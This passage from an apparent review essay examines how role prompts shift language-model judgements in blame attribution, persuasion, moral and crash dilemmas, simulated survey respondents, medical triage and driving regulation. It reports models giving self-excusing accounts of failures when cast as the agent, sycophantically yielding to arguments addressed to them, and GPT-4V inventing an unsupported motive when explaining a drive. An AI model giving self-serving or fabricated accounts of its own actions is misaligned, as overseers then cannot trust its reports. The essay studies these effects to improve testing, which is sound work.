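In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models shift blame in the same way. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of failed tasks in areas such as coding, translation and customer service. In half, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks) worked for a person, and in the other half, one agent planned the work and another carried it out. Each failure had two plausible causes, such as a careless translation and a vague request.

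Six models judged every record twice, each time blaming either the agent or its circumstances. The system message told them once to reflect on their own work and once to audit someone else's, while the record stayed the same. The table shows how many verdicts out of 100 changed with the role, and how many of those changes were self-excusing, meaning that the model blamed circumstances when it was the agent and blamed the agent when it was the auditor.

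| Model | Person and agent: changed | Self-excusing | Two agents: changed | Self-excusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 6 | 5 | 26 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 22 | 33 | 23 |
| GPT-5 mini | 18 | 17 | 28 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15 | 13 | 39 | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33 | 29 | 32 | 29 |
| QwQ-32B | 21 | 18 | 29 | 25 |

Nearly all the changed verdicts were self-excusing, which is good evidence that the role caused the changes. Random variation between runs would have sent about half of them each way. The exception is GPT-5.1 with a human user, where the changes split five to one, which could easily be chance. It blamed the agent in 94% of those cases in both roles.

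Li and colleagues say that the effect appears in over 20% of cases for most models. It passed that level in all six models when two agents worked together, but in only three when an agent worked for a person. The study had no neutral prompt, so the results don't show whether the agent role made the models too lenient or the auditor role made them too harsh.

According to the team, telling a model to be objective usually produced more defensive excuses. To counter this, they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B. The trained system, ReTAS, first gives the explanation that suits its role, then checks it against the evidence from the opposite side, and finally settles on a cause. Its training examples came in pairs, one starting from a defensive role and the other from a critical one, and both had to reach the same conclusion. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the system for naming the right cause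 and, with twice the weight, for solving the task.

This training required failures with a known cause. On FinQA, a set of financial questions, the model had to calculate an answer from the documents it received. A failure had an external cause if the documents lacked a necessary fact, and was caused by the model if they contained everything it needed.

ReTAS identified the right cause in 71.2% of FinQA cases, compared with 54.9% for the best of three larger models without this training. Its verdict changed with the role in 12.4% of cases, compared with 18.1% for that model. On a second task, writing database queries, its verdict changed in 21.9% of cases, only slightly below the best larger model's 25.0%. ReTAS's training also included these kinds of tasks, which probably accounts for some of its advantage. The prompts in this test described one role as defensive and the other as critical,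 so some of the changes may come from the models following instructions.

None of the failures involved driving, but when asked to explain a recorded drive as its driver, GPT-4V gave a motive it had no evidence for. So a model's account of its own near miss already deserves some suspicion. A researcher could ask a model to judge the same near miss as the driver and as a crash investigator, then check the vehicle's records wherever the verdicts differ.

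### Easier to persuade from the inside

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters mark a reply with a delta symbol if it changes their mind. The team collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. Eight models judged every reply, first as the original poster and then as an observer predicting the poster's reaction.

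All eight were harder to persuade as observers. The change was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. These figures follow from its published error rates, with d′ for sensitivity and c for the response criterion, as in the street-safety example:

| Gemini's role | Accepted replies that persuaded the poster | Accepted replies that did not | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original poster | 84% | 75% | 0.3 | −0.8 |
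| Observer | 24% | 17% | 0.2 | +0.8 |

Gemini was poor at telling persuasive replies from unpersuasive ones in both roles, but its role changed how readily it said that a reply had worked. The other models also agreed only slightly with the real posters when they played the poster, scoring from 0.08 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Chen and colleagues measured how much each judgement depended on nine features of the text, such as length, links and confident wording. For most features, the models' weights were closer to real people's when they acted as observers than when they acted as posters. As posters, the models were far more reluctant than real people to change their view when the original post was long. As observers, they gave its length much less weight. But their weights moved further from people's for two features, the length of the reply and how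 often the original post used words like "I" and "my".

The observer role therefore made the models use evidence somewhat more as people do, but it also made their mistakes more one-sided. The success rate fell by 23.5 to 26 percentage points for replies that used logical argument and by 14 to 20 points for replies that relied only on emotion or credibility, so the shift wasn't purely a change in threshold.

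People usually show the opposite pattern, called the third-person effect, in which they think persuasive messages influence others more than themselves. Chen and colleagues suspect the models' reversal comes from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is talking to the model. A model playing the poster receives the argument as a message addressed to it, while an observer only reads about it. If they are right, a model playing a driver might give in too easily when a simulated passenger urges it to hurry, and a model asked as an observer what the driver would do might underestimate the pressure.

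A model's judgment may also depend on whether an account is in the first or third person. *What Did They Mean?* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2026) asked three models about ambiguous situations, such as a supervisor who had turned cold. The models went along with the user's interpretation in 13 of 36 answers to first-person accounts and 7 of 36 to third-person ones. With only 72 answers, a gap of this size could be chance, and one author did all the coding. The study changed who was telling the story and left the model in its usual role as an assistant.

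### Dilemmas in the first and third person

A model's judgement also depends on which participant it plays. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) had models score moral dilemmas as an outsider, as the narrator and as the person opposed to the narrator. GPT-4o's average scores were 2.72, 3.30 and 1.82, and Llama 4 Maverick's were 2.71, 3.83 and 2.28. For both models, the outsider's score fell between those of the two parties, as it would if each party favoured its own side. This suggests that there is no single "first-person effect" to correct for. Casting a model as the driver or as the cyclist in the same near miss may move its verdict in opposite directions.

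The effect also appears when the input includes images. *ABHBench* (2026) puts models in the position of an android that has to decide whether to shoot. Rewriting the prompts in the third person, with the same images, dialogue and answer options, changed the models' decisions. The paper concludes that third-person results can't substitute for first-person behaviour.

Two studies suggest that a model follows an assigned outlook more closely when it describes someone else. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) gave models a moral outlook and measured how far their political positions moved. A utilitarian outlook, which judges actions by their overall consequences, moved those positions 3.67 units in the first person and 5.37 in the third. *CLASH* (2025) found that models did worse on high-stakes dilemmas in the first person and were mostly easier to steer towards a given value in the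 third. One exception was steering towards safety over self-esteem, which worked particularly well in the first person.

The exception may be another case of the default assistant's preferences, here for safety, influencing its answers in a first-person role. If so, asking "What would a reckless driver do here?" might produce more reckless answers than telling the model "You are a reckless driver". This would fit the vision experiments, in which models estimated people's errors better than they reproduced them.

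### Scoring choices in the Moral Machine

The largest collection of human answers to crash dilemmas comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that gathered 40 million decisions from around the world. In each scenario, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and it must either continue or swerve. The choice might be between killing three elderly people crossing against a red signal and killing the car's three passengers.

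*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) generated 50,000 of these scenarios as text for models to answer. Each varies some of nine factors: age, gender, social status, fitness, species, the number of lives, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, whether the car has to swerve, and whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians.

Researchers score each factor with the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For age, this is

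AMCE = P(spared | young) − P(spared | elderly),

averaged over the other factors. If a model spares young characters 70% of the time and elderly ones 30% of the time, its score is 0.40. Zero means no preference, and a negative score means that it favours the elderly. The nine scores together form a profile, and the distance between two profiles is

D = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + ... + (a₉ − b₉)²],

where a and b are the two sets of scores.

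In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) gave 10,000 scenarios to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, both without a persona and with 14 personas. The personas formed seven opposing pairs based on age, education, gender, income, politics, religion and culture.

Political personas changed GPT-4o's decisions more than any other kind. Its conservative and progressive profiles were 0.48 apart, mainly because the conservative persona favoured people of high social status and the progressive one favoured people of low status. If social status accounted for the whole difference, that would equal a change from +0.24 to −0.24 on that factor. Politics also had a strong effect on the other two models, which were more sensitive than GPT-4o to every other kind of persona. Human conservatives and progressives gave nearly the same answers.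 Age and gender made the most difference among human respondents, and no group's average preference reversed on any factor.

The next table shows how far each model's profile was from that of real people matching the persona. Lower is better.

| Persona | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.852 | 1.015 | 1.225 |
| Older | 0.707 | 0.771 | 1.278 |
| Younger | 0.954 | 0.894 | 1.315 |
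| Man | 0.736 | 0.860 | 1.278 |
| Woman | 0.878 | 0.915 | 1.177 |
| Conservative | 0.901 | 1.077 | 1.174 |
| Progressive | 1.160 | 0.994 | 1.259 |

When GPT-4o was asked to play a progressive, its judgments were further from those of real progressives than its judgments without a persona were from those of people in general. The model seems to have applied a political stereotype to a question on which politics hardly matters.

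Personas don't always make a simulation worse. For 13 of the 14 personas, GPT-3.5's decisions were closer to those of the matching people than they were without a persona. Llama 2's figures are less reliable because it often refused to choose. It gave a clear answer to 93% of scenarios without a persona, but to only 7% as a conservative and 6% as a very religious person.

All three models are old, and larger ones come closer to human answers without any persona. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. He found that distance from the human profile falls with size S roughly as

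D ∝ S^(−0.10).

A model ten times as large is therefore about 21% closer to people, since 10^(−0.10) is 0.79. Halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Size explains only about half of the variation, and Takemoto had to estimate the sizes of commercial models. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, especially among smaller models.

A model whose decisions are closer to people's isn't necessarily better. Moral Machine participants preferred to spare the young, the fit and people of high status. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, as Kallioinen and colleagues note, strictly prohibits distinctions by age, gender or physical condition in unavoidable accidents, so a model that matched those preferences perfectly would break the commission's rule.

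### The missing passenger and pedestrian

None of the 14 personas was a driver, a passenger or a pedestrian. The Moral Machine compares the lives of passengers and pedestrians, but the model deciding between them isn't in the scene. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) asks models whether a car should kill its passenger or ten pedestrians. This dilemma closely follows the survey by Bonnefon and colleagues, and it also gives the model no position in the scene.

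The experiments by Mayer and colleagues would be easy to repeat with a multimodal model because their sketches showed everyone the same view and only the text assigned a role. Researchers could give a model the same sketches with the role of passenger, pedestrian or observer, or with no role, and compare the shifts in its judgments with those of the 1,390 people. Virtual reality experiments would be less convenient to adapt because they change the picture along with the role.

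*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that when a dilemma involves self-interest, models can differ in who they take "I" to be and what that person stands to lose. A model told that it is the passenger might answer as a person who could die, or as an AI with no life at stake. If it answered as an AI and chose to let the passenger die, the choice would look like self-sacrifice. Researchers could detect this confusion by also asking the model who would be killed under each option.

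### Whether crash dilemmas say anything about driving

Critics object that these dilemmas have little to do with real driving. In the Moral Machine, the car can't brake, and the scenario specifies exactly who will die and even people's social status. Real drivers can usually slow down and must act on uncertain information. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that their own scenarios left out uncertainty.

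They reply that even very rare events will happen once millions of self-driving cars are on the road, and that programmers must decide in advance what the cars should do. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, argues that automated cars will sometimes crash even if every sensor and program works perfectly. A car can predict the results of several possible paths before a collision, so choosing one of them can be a moral decision.

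A better reply, which Kallioinen and colleagues take from later work by Bonnefon's team, is that the dilemmas represent conflicts that appear in statistics. Self-driving cars might reduce total deaths while increasing the share of victims who are pedestrians. This could result from many small decisions about speed and distance, without any car ever having to choose between two particular people.

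This reply justifies asking people how they want risk to be shared, but it doesn't make a model's forced choice a good predictor of how the model would drive. Even people's decisions can depend on whether they are driving. Kallioinen and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants programming a self-driving car were more willing to endanger its occupants than participants driving in a simulator were. A more realistic test for a model would use a narrow road with a cyclist ahead and a lorry coming the other way, where giving the cyclist more room puts the car at greater risk. Researchers could measure how much room the model leaves when it drives and compare that with how much it recommends as the cyclist and as a bystander.

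## When can a role-played human judgement count as safety evidence?

How much checking a role-played judgement needs depends on its use. It can help a safety team decide what to test. It can replace a test on people only if someone has already compared the model's judgements with real people's answers to the same kind of question and counted the model's dangerous mistakes separately.

### What a wrong answer costs

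Suppose a learner driver uploads a photo of a junction and asks a model to assess it in the role of a driving instructor. If the model overlooks a stop sign, as GPT-4o did with 45% of those in the Japanese dashcam study, the learner may still see it. The mistake does little harm if the learner has time to check the advice and knows enough to doubt it, but beginners, who are the most likely to ask, often lack the time or the knowledge.

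When a model chooses the car's speed or path, a wrong answer can cause a crash, as it did in a quarter of Gemini's merging trials. A human supervisor may have only a second or two to take over, so something faster has to catch the error, such as an emergency braking system that has its own sensors and doesn't rely on the model.

Errors are hardest to notice when a model replaces people in a safety assessment, because the people who could point them out don't take part. Suppose a carmaker asked 500 simulated older drivers whether they could read a new dashboard warning. Models told that they had blurred vision still named nearly every object in clear photos, so the simulated drivers would probably read the warning too. The carmaker might then see nothing wrong in the results and sell thousands of cars with a display that some owners can't read.

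### The case for simulated respondents

Social scientists have argued for several years about whether models can replace people, mostly in surveys. In *Out of One, Many*, the study of American voters mentioned at the beginning, Argyle and colleagues built each first-person biography from up to ten facts, such as race, age, party and church attendance. They compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the two main candidates after words such as "In 2016, I voted for", and counted the more probable candidate as the simulated vote.

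The simulated vote matched the participant's own in 85% of cases for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020, although GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. The match was much better when the biography made the vote easy to predict. It was 97% for strong partisans in all three elections, but 59%, 62% and 53% for people who leaned towards neither party, where guessing would get about 50%. A rule that assigned everyone their own party's candidate would probably match most partisans too, but the main comparison did not include such a rule as a control.

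The averages were also close but not exact. In 2020, GPT-3 gave Trump 47.2% of the vote on average, compared with 41.2% among the participants. Argyle and colleagues do not claim to simulate individuals. They recommend using simulated samples to try out questions and choose hypotheses before paying human participants. Generating the simulated answers for one of their studies cost $29.

Models simulate people better when given more information about each person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, last revised November 2026), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for two hours each. The participants also completed surveys and behavioural experiments. Models then predicted each person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

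| What the prediction used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The person's interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| A model fine-tuned on other participants' data | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

People gave the same answer only 79.5% of the time, so we shouldn't expect any simulation to do much better. Combining interviews with survey answers closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographic persona and this ceiling. It also closed about half of the typical gap on eight measures of distortion, such as answers that vary too little.

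However, interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of economic choices with real money at stake, and the simulated people remained too rational in economic games. Driving is probably more like those choices than like answering an opinion survey, since drivers act under pressure and face the consequences. An interview about how someone drives may therefore predict what they say about driving better than it predicts what they do at a junction.

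The kind of information matters as well. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had a language model write personas from people's film reviews, shopping histories or survey answers. Thirty simulated respondents then predicted how a demographic group would answer each question, and the team averaged their predictions. They measured the error as

TVD = ½ × Σ |share of people choosing an option − predicted share|,

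where the sum covers all the answer options. If people split 60–40 and the model predicts 50–50, the error is 0.10.

On the General Social Survey, the error was 0.169 with no information about the group and 0.151 with a single fact, such as "You are Male". It was 0.163 with personas based on shopping histories and 0.169 with those based on film reviews, the same as with no information. Personas based on answers to other questions in the same survey worked better, especially for small groups. For a driving study, this suggests starting from a person's earlier responses to road scenes instead of an invented life story.

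Results from other studies vary just as much. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a system that simulated 57 surveys about personal-care products. Its product rankings matched the human results almost as well as a repeat of the surveys would have, reaching about 90% of human test–retest reliability. In a European survey, adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52, which still leaves most of the variation between countries unexplained.

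Newer models still produce simulated responses that differ from those of real people. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a fast and a slow method of simulating survey samples with GPT-5.4, and both produced samples that differed meaningfully from the human ones. The fast method was at least as accurate as the slow one, so the extra computing time did not improve accuracy.

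One reason is that models estimate people's answers better than they reproduce them, as in the vision experiments. In an example from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model correctly describes a 70–30 split between two answers but, when asked for one answer at a time, picks the more common one in all 200 attempts. This matters for safety because dangerous behaviour is usually the less common response. If 5% of drivers would fail to yield at a junction and a model gives every simulated driver the typical response, all the drivers in the test will yield.

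### Outsiders' ideas of a group

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested whether models assigned an identity answer more like members of that group or like outsiders imagining its members. The study involved 3,200 people and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they thought a member of another group would. Four models, including GPT-4, were assigned the same identities.

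Wang and colleagues used six measures of similarity to compare each model's answers with both sets of human answers. This table shows how often the models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations:

| Identity | "What is it like to be" this person? | Political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 comparisons | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
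| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

The six measures score the same answers, so these counts are weaker evidence than the same number of separate experiments. But Wang and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Online text rarely states its author's identity, and a passage that mentions blindness may well come from a sighted person. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. A blind person with views on immigration might never think to bring this up.

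A carmaker that used a model to simulate older drivers would face the same problem. If the model has learned mainly from what younger people write about old age, its answers will tend to confirm what a young design team already assumes.

The models' answers also varied less than those of real group members by nearly every measure. Across 100 replies, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to use only three of the five answer categories. Raising the temperature setting, which makes word choice more random, did not solve this, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

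The misportrayal depended on the task. Wang and colleagues found none when models judged whether messages were offensive or rewrote text more positively, because identity made little difference to those answers. Identifying Black personas by typical names instead of by race also brought their answers closer to those of real Black participants, with a few exceptions. The models date from 2023, but Wang and colleagues expect the problem to persist as long as developers train models to predict online text in the same way. The researchers accept simulated participants in some cases, such as pilot studies or studies with material that could distress real people.

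### A game that models had not memorised

Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, tested behaviour instead of opinions. In their game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 20 guarantees 20 shekels, but 19 beats a player who asks for 20, 18 beats 19, and so on. The number a player chooses suggests how many steps ahead they are thinking.

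Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times on each of eight models and compared the results with the choices of 108 people from an earlier experiment. People typically chose 17. Most of the models chose 19 or 20, and every model's pattern of choices differed significantly from the human one. Larger models were not consistently more human-like.

Small changes to the prompt substantially changed the models' answers. GPT-3.5 answered differently when the researchers told it to be a human player or a rational one, and models also answered differently in English and Chinese. Gao and colleagues then gave the models personas based on the ages, incomes, religions and other details of 143 new participants, but this made their choices neither more varied nor more human-like.

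Only a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on the original participants' choices and reasons produced a pattern statistically indistinguishable from theirs. It had learned from the data it had to reproduce, so this result is weak evidence that it would predict people's behaviour in another game.

The researchers also checked whether the models had memorized the experiment. When asked to write out the instructions for a famous game that tests the same kind of reasoning, the models got them right 75% to 100% of the time, but they almost never did so for the shekel game. Earlier successes on famous experiments may therefore be partly due to memorization. The same risk applies to road tests if their scenes come from published hazard-perception videos with answers available online.

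These models date from early 2024, and a money game is very different from driving. But the studies for and against simulated respondents are more compatible than they first appear. Simulations do best when the question is familiar, the persona contains facts that predict the answer, and the researcher wants a group average. Safety assessors often have to evaluate a new design and identify which people would fail, and simulations have done worst at these tasks.

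### Medical roles help in one setting and harm in another

Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested roles in dangerous medical decisions more directly in *The Persona Paradox*. They gave five medical language models descriptions of patients and asked whether each patient should stay at home, seek routine care or go to emergency care. The cases came from 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or a brief stroke-like attack, and from 201 descriptions of more routine complaints.

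Each role was one sentence, such as "You are an ED [emergency department] nurse". The rest of the prompt stayed the same, and the comparison included a condition with no role and one with a "helpful assistant" role. This design isolates the effect of the role much better than most of the driving studies do.

In the emergency cases, the roles of emergency physician and emergency nurse raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points and made the models' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. In the primary-care cases, the same roles lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Across all the cases combined, accuracy improved modestly, which on its own would have hidden the harm in primary care.

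A shift in the response criterion could produce this pattern without any better medical judgement. The medical roles generally made the models choose emergency care more often, by up to 21 percentage points. The table shows how that could work, using invented numbers and only two choices, emergency care or not:

| | Without the role | With the role |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies sent to emergency care | 60% | 80% |
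| Other patients sent to emergency care | 10% | 25% |
| Accuracy where 80% of patients are emergencies | 66% | 79% |
| Accuracy where 10% of patients are emergencies | 87% | 75.5% |

Sensitivity (d′) is about 1.5 in both columns, so only the threshold has moved. This shift helps where emergencies are common but hurts where they are rare. Abdullahi and colleagues did not calculate sensitivity, so their results don't show how much of the real change came from such a shift. They also tested only emergency roles, and a family doctor's role might have done better in primary care.

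Describing the role as cautious or bold gave even less control. HuatuoGPT-72B chose emergency care for 72% of patients when told to be a cautious emergency physician and 69% when told to be a bold one. MedGemma-27B did the reverse, choosing it for 85% as the cautious physician and 87% as the bold one. Adding "cautious" to make a medical model safer could therefore have the opposite effect.

Medical roles looked more helpful when the researchers compared written advice on safety questions. Three clinicians judged 50 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was written under a medical role, and the clinicians did not know which. They preferred the medical-role answer in 77.5% of the judgements where they were at least 50% confident. But the clinicians were also co-authors, and the researchers had selected pairs on which all three AI judges agreed.

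Those AI judges had preferred the medical role in exactly half of the pairs. The clinicians must have disagreed with them fairly often, unless the clinicians' confident judgements came from an unbalanced subset of the pairs. This is a reason for caution when only an AI judge has found that a role made advice safer. When the clinicians assessed the models' reasoning on the patient cases instead, they had low confidence in 95.9% of their judgements.

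### The human driver in the law

Laws on automated driving also use an imagined human as a standard. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard does not describe how such a driver would act in a particular situation.

UN Regulation 157, which has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, is more specific. Its guidance includes a mathematical model of a competent and careful driver. When another car cuts in from the next lane, this driver behaves as follows:

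| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Starts to perceive the risk | When the other car is 0.375 m from the centre of its lane |
| Assesses the risk | 0.4 seconds |
| Starts to brake | 0.75 seconds later |
| Reaches full braking | 0.6 seconds after that, at 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity |

Suppose the driver is approaching the other car at 10 metres per second and the other car keeps a steady speed. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before braking starts, by another 5.5 metres as the braking builds up, and by 3.9 metres under full braking. So the driver needs a gap of about 21 metres. If the gap is much shorter, even a competent and careful driver would crash, and the regulation doesn't require the automated system to avoid the collision.

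A newer UN rule covers automated driving much more broadly. UN member states adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), and it is due to take effect in January 2027. UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the negotiations on vehicle rules, identifies it as UN Regulation 185 in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

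The new rule requires an automated system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). Manufacturers also need audited safety management, credible test methods, continuous monitoring after sale and equipment that records safety data. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the draft that negotiators approved in January, which used the phrase "competent and careful human driver".

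In mid-2026, negotiators were still discussing how to apply the phrase "competent and careful driver". In UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the UK proposed that manufacturers should explain how they determine how safe such a driver is. They could use a reference driver, as in Regulation 157, or a behaviour-based approach, and they would have to account for national differences. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that the wider guidance was also still in draft, with a revised version expected that September.

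Telling a model "You are a competent and careful driver" does not fix a reaction time or a braking force, even though the prompt uses almost the same words as the law. In the merging task, o3 and Gemini drove very differently with the same prompt, so if the prompted model defined the legal standard, choosing a different model would change that standard. A provider could also change it by updating the model.

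The mathematical driver might also be unrealistic, but if 0.75 seconds is too slow or too fast, engineers can compare it with measurements of real drivers and argue for a different number. Anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same answer. With a prompted driver, a manufacturer and a regulator could get different answers from the same scene and have no obvious way to decide which one the law requires.

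The prompted driver's one real advantage is that a language model can respond to almost any scene a tester describes. Regulation 157's formula applies to a few situations, such as a car cutting in, and does not cover a child standing beside an ice-cream van. This makes the model useful for suggesting situations that the formulas leave out, and perhaps for controlling other cars in a simulation. A manufacturer that used it in simulated safety tests would presumably have to show that it was realistic enough, because the new rule also applies strict credibility criteria to virtual testing tools.

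### How to test a role-played judge

Suppose a carmaker wants to use a model with the role "You are a 78-year-old driver" to predict which road scenes real drivers of that age would call dangerous. Chen suggests four checks for such simulations in *Telling Is Not Seeing*:

- Compare the persona with people who have the condition it describes.
- Compare it with a rule that uses only the facts in the persona.
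- Check individual items and people, as well as averages.
- Keep the model's estimates of people's answers separate from the answers it gives itself.

For the first check, the carmaker needs drivers in their late seventies to judge a set of new scenes, because the model may have memorised published ones. Some drivers should judge the scenes twice, because their own consistency shows how much agreement it is reasonable to expect. If recruiting enough older drivers is too expensive, the carmaker has no way to know whether the simulation works.

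The model should then judge the same scenes with and without the role, keeping the rest of the prompt unchanged. The team also needs the fact-only control, such as a formula that predicts the danger rating from the driver's age and the speed of traffic. If the model without the role or the fact-only control does as well as the model with the role, the role adds nothing.

The wording of the role needs testing too. The team could write five versions in advance, such as "You are 78 and have driven for decades", and report all five results. Choosing the best version afterwards would make the role look better than it is, as in the study that reported only the best of six prompts. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) raises the same concern about other choices, including the model, its temperature and the amount of demographic detail, any of which can change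 how closely simulated answers match human ones.

A model's average error can match people's even when the model makes different mistakes. In one of Chen's tests, Qwen2.5-VL-72B appeared, on average, to be fooled by the illusion with arrow-like fins almost exactly as much as people were. Comparing the answers picture by picture showed that the model was misled only by outward fins, whereas people misjudge the line whether the fins point inwards or outwards. The model seems to have counted part of the fins as part of the line.

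The same thing can happen with road scenes. Suppose people judge 100 scenes and call five of them hazardous. Two models each agree with people on 95 scenes:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards recognised | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Safe scenes called hazardous | 0 of 95 | 5 of 95 |
| Agreement with people | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement beyond chance (κ) | 0 | 0.64 |

Judge A calls every scene safe and misses all five hazards, so a program that ignored the pictures could do just as well. Judge B finds every hazard but raises five false alarms. If a missed hazard counts 100 times as much as a false alarm, Judge A's errors total 500 points and Judge B's total 5.

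The last row of the table shows how much better the agreement is than chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Judge A never answers "hazardous", so its expected agreement is 95% and its κ is 0. Judge B calls 10% of scenes hazardous, which gives an expected agreement of 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% and a κ of 0.64. But κ weights misses and false alarms equally, so the team still has to report them separately.

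The use of the model determines which mistakes are dangerous. If it advises drivers or controls a car, the dangerous mistake is missing a hazard. If it simulates an older driver in a design study, noticing a hazard that real older drivers overlook is also dangerous, so the team should count the scenes that real drivers got wrong and simulated drivers got right.

Five hazards are also far too few to show that Judge B is safe. If a judge misses a share m of hazards, the chance that it catches n in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. A judge that missed 45% of hazards would still catch all five about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%, a judge would have to catch about 300 hazards in a row.

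If only one scene in 20 contains a hazard, a random sample would need about 6,000 scenes to include 300 hazardous ones. It is more practical to collect hazardous scenes deliberately and add enough ordinary ones to measure false alarms. The hazards should also be varied, since 300 pictures of pedestrians on crossings would show little about how the model responds to cyclists at night.

Passing this test is evidence only for the model version, prompt and kinds of scene that the team used. Gao and colleagues found small but statistically significant changes when they repeated their game with the same models at different times. A team that relies on a model through its provider's website or software should therefore record the exact version and rerun the hazard scenes after every update.
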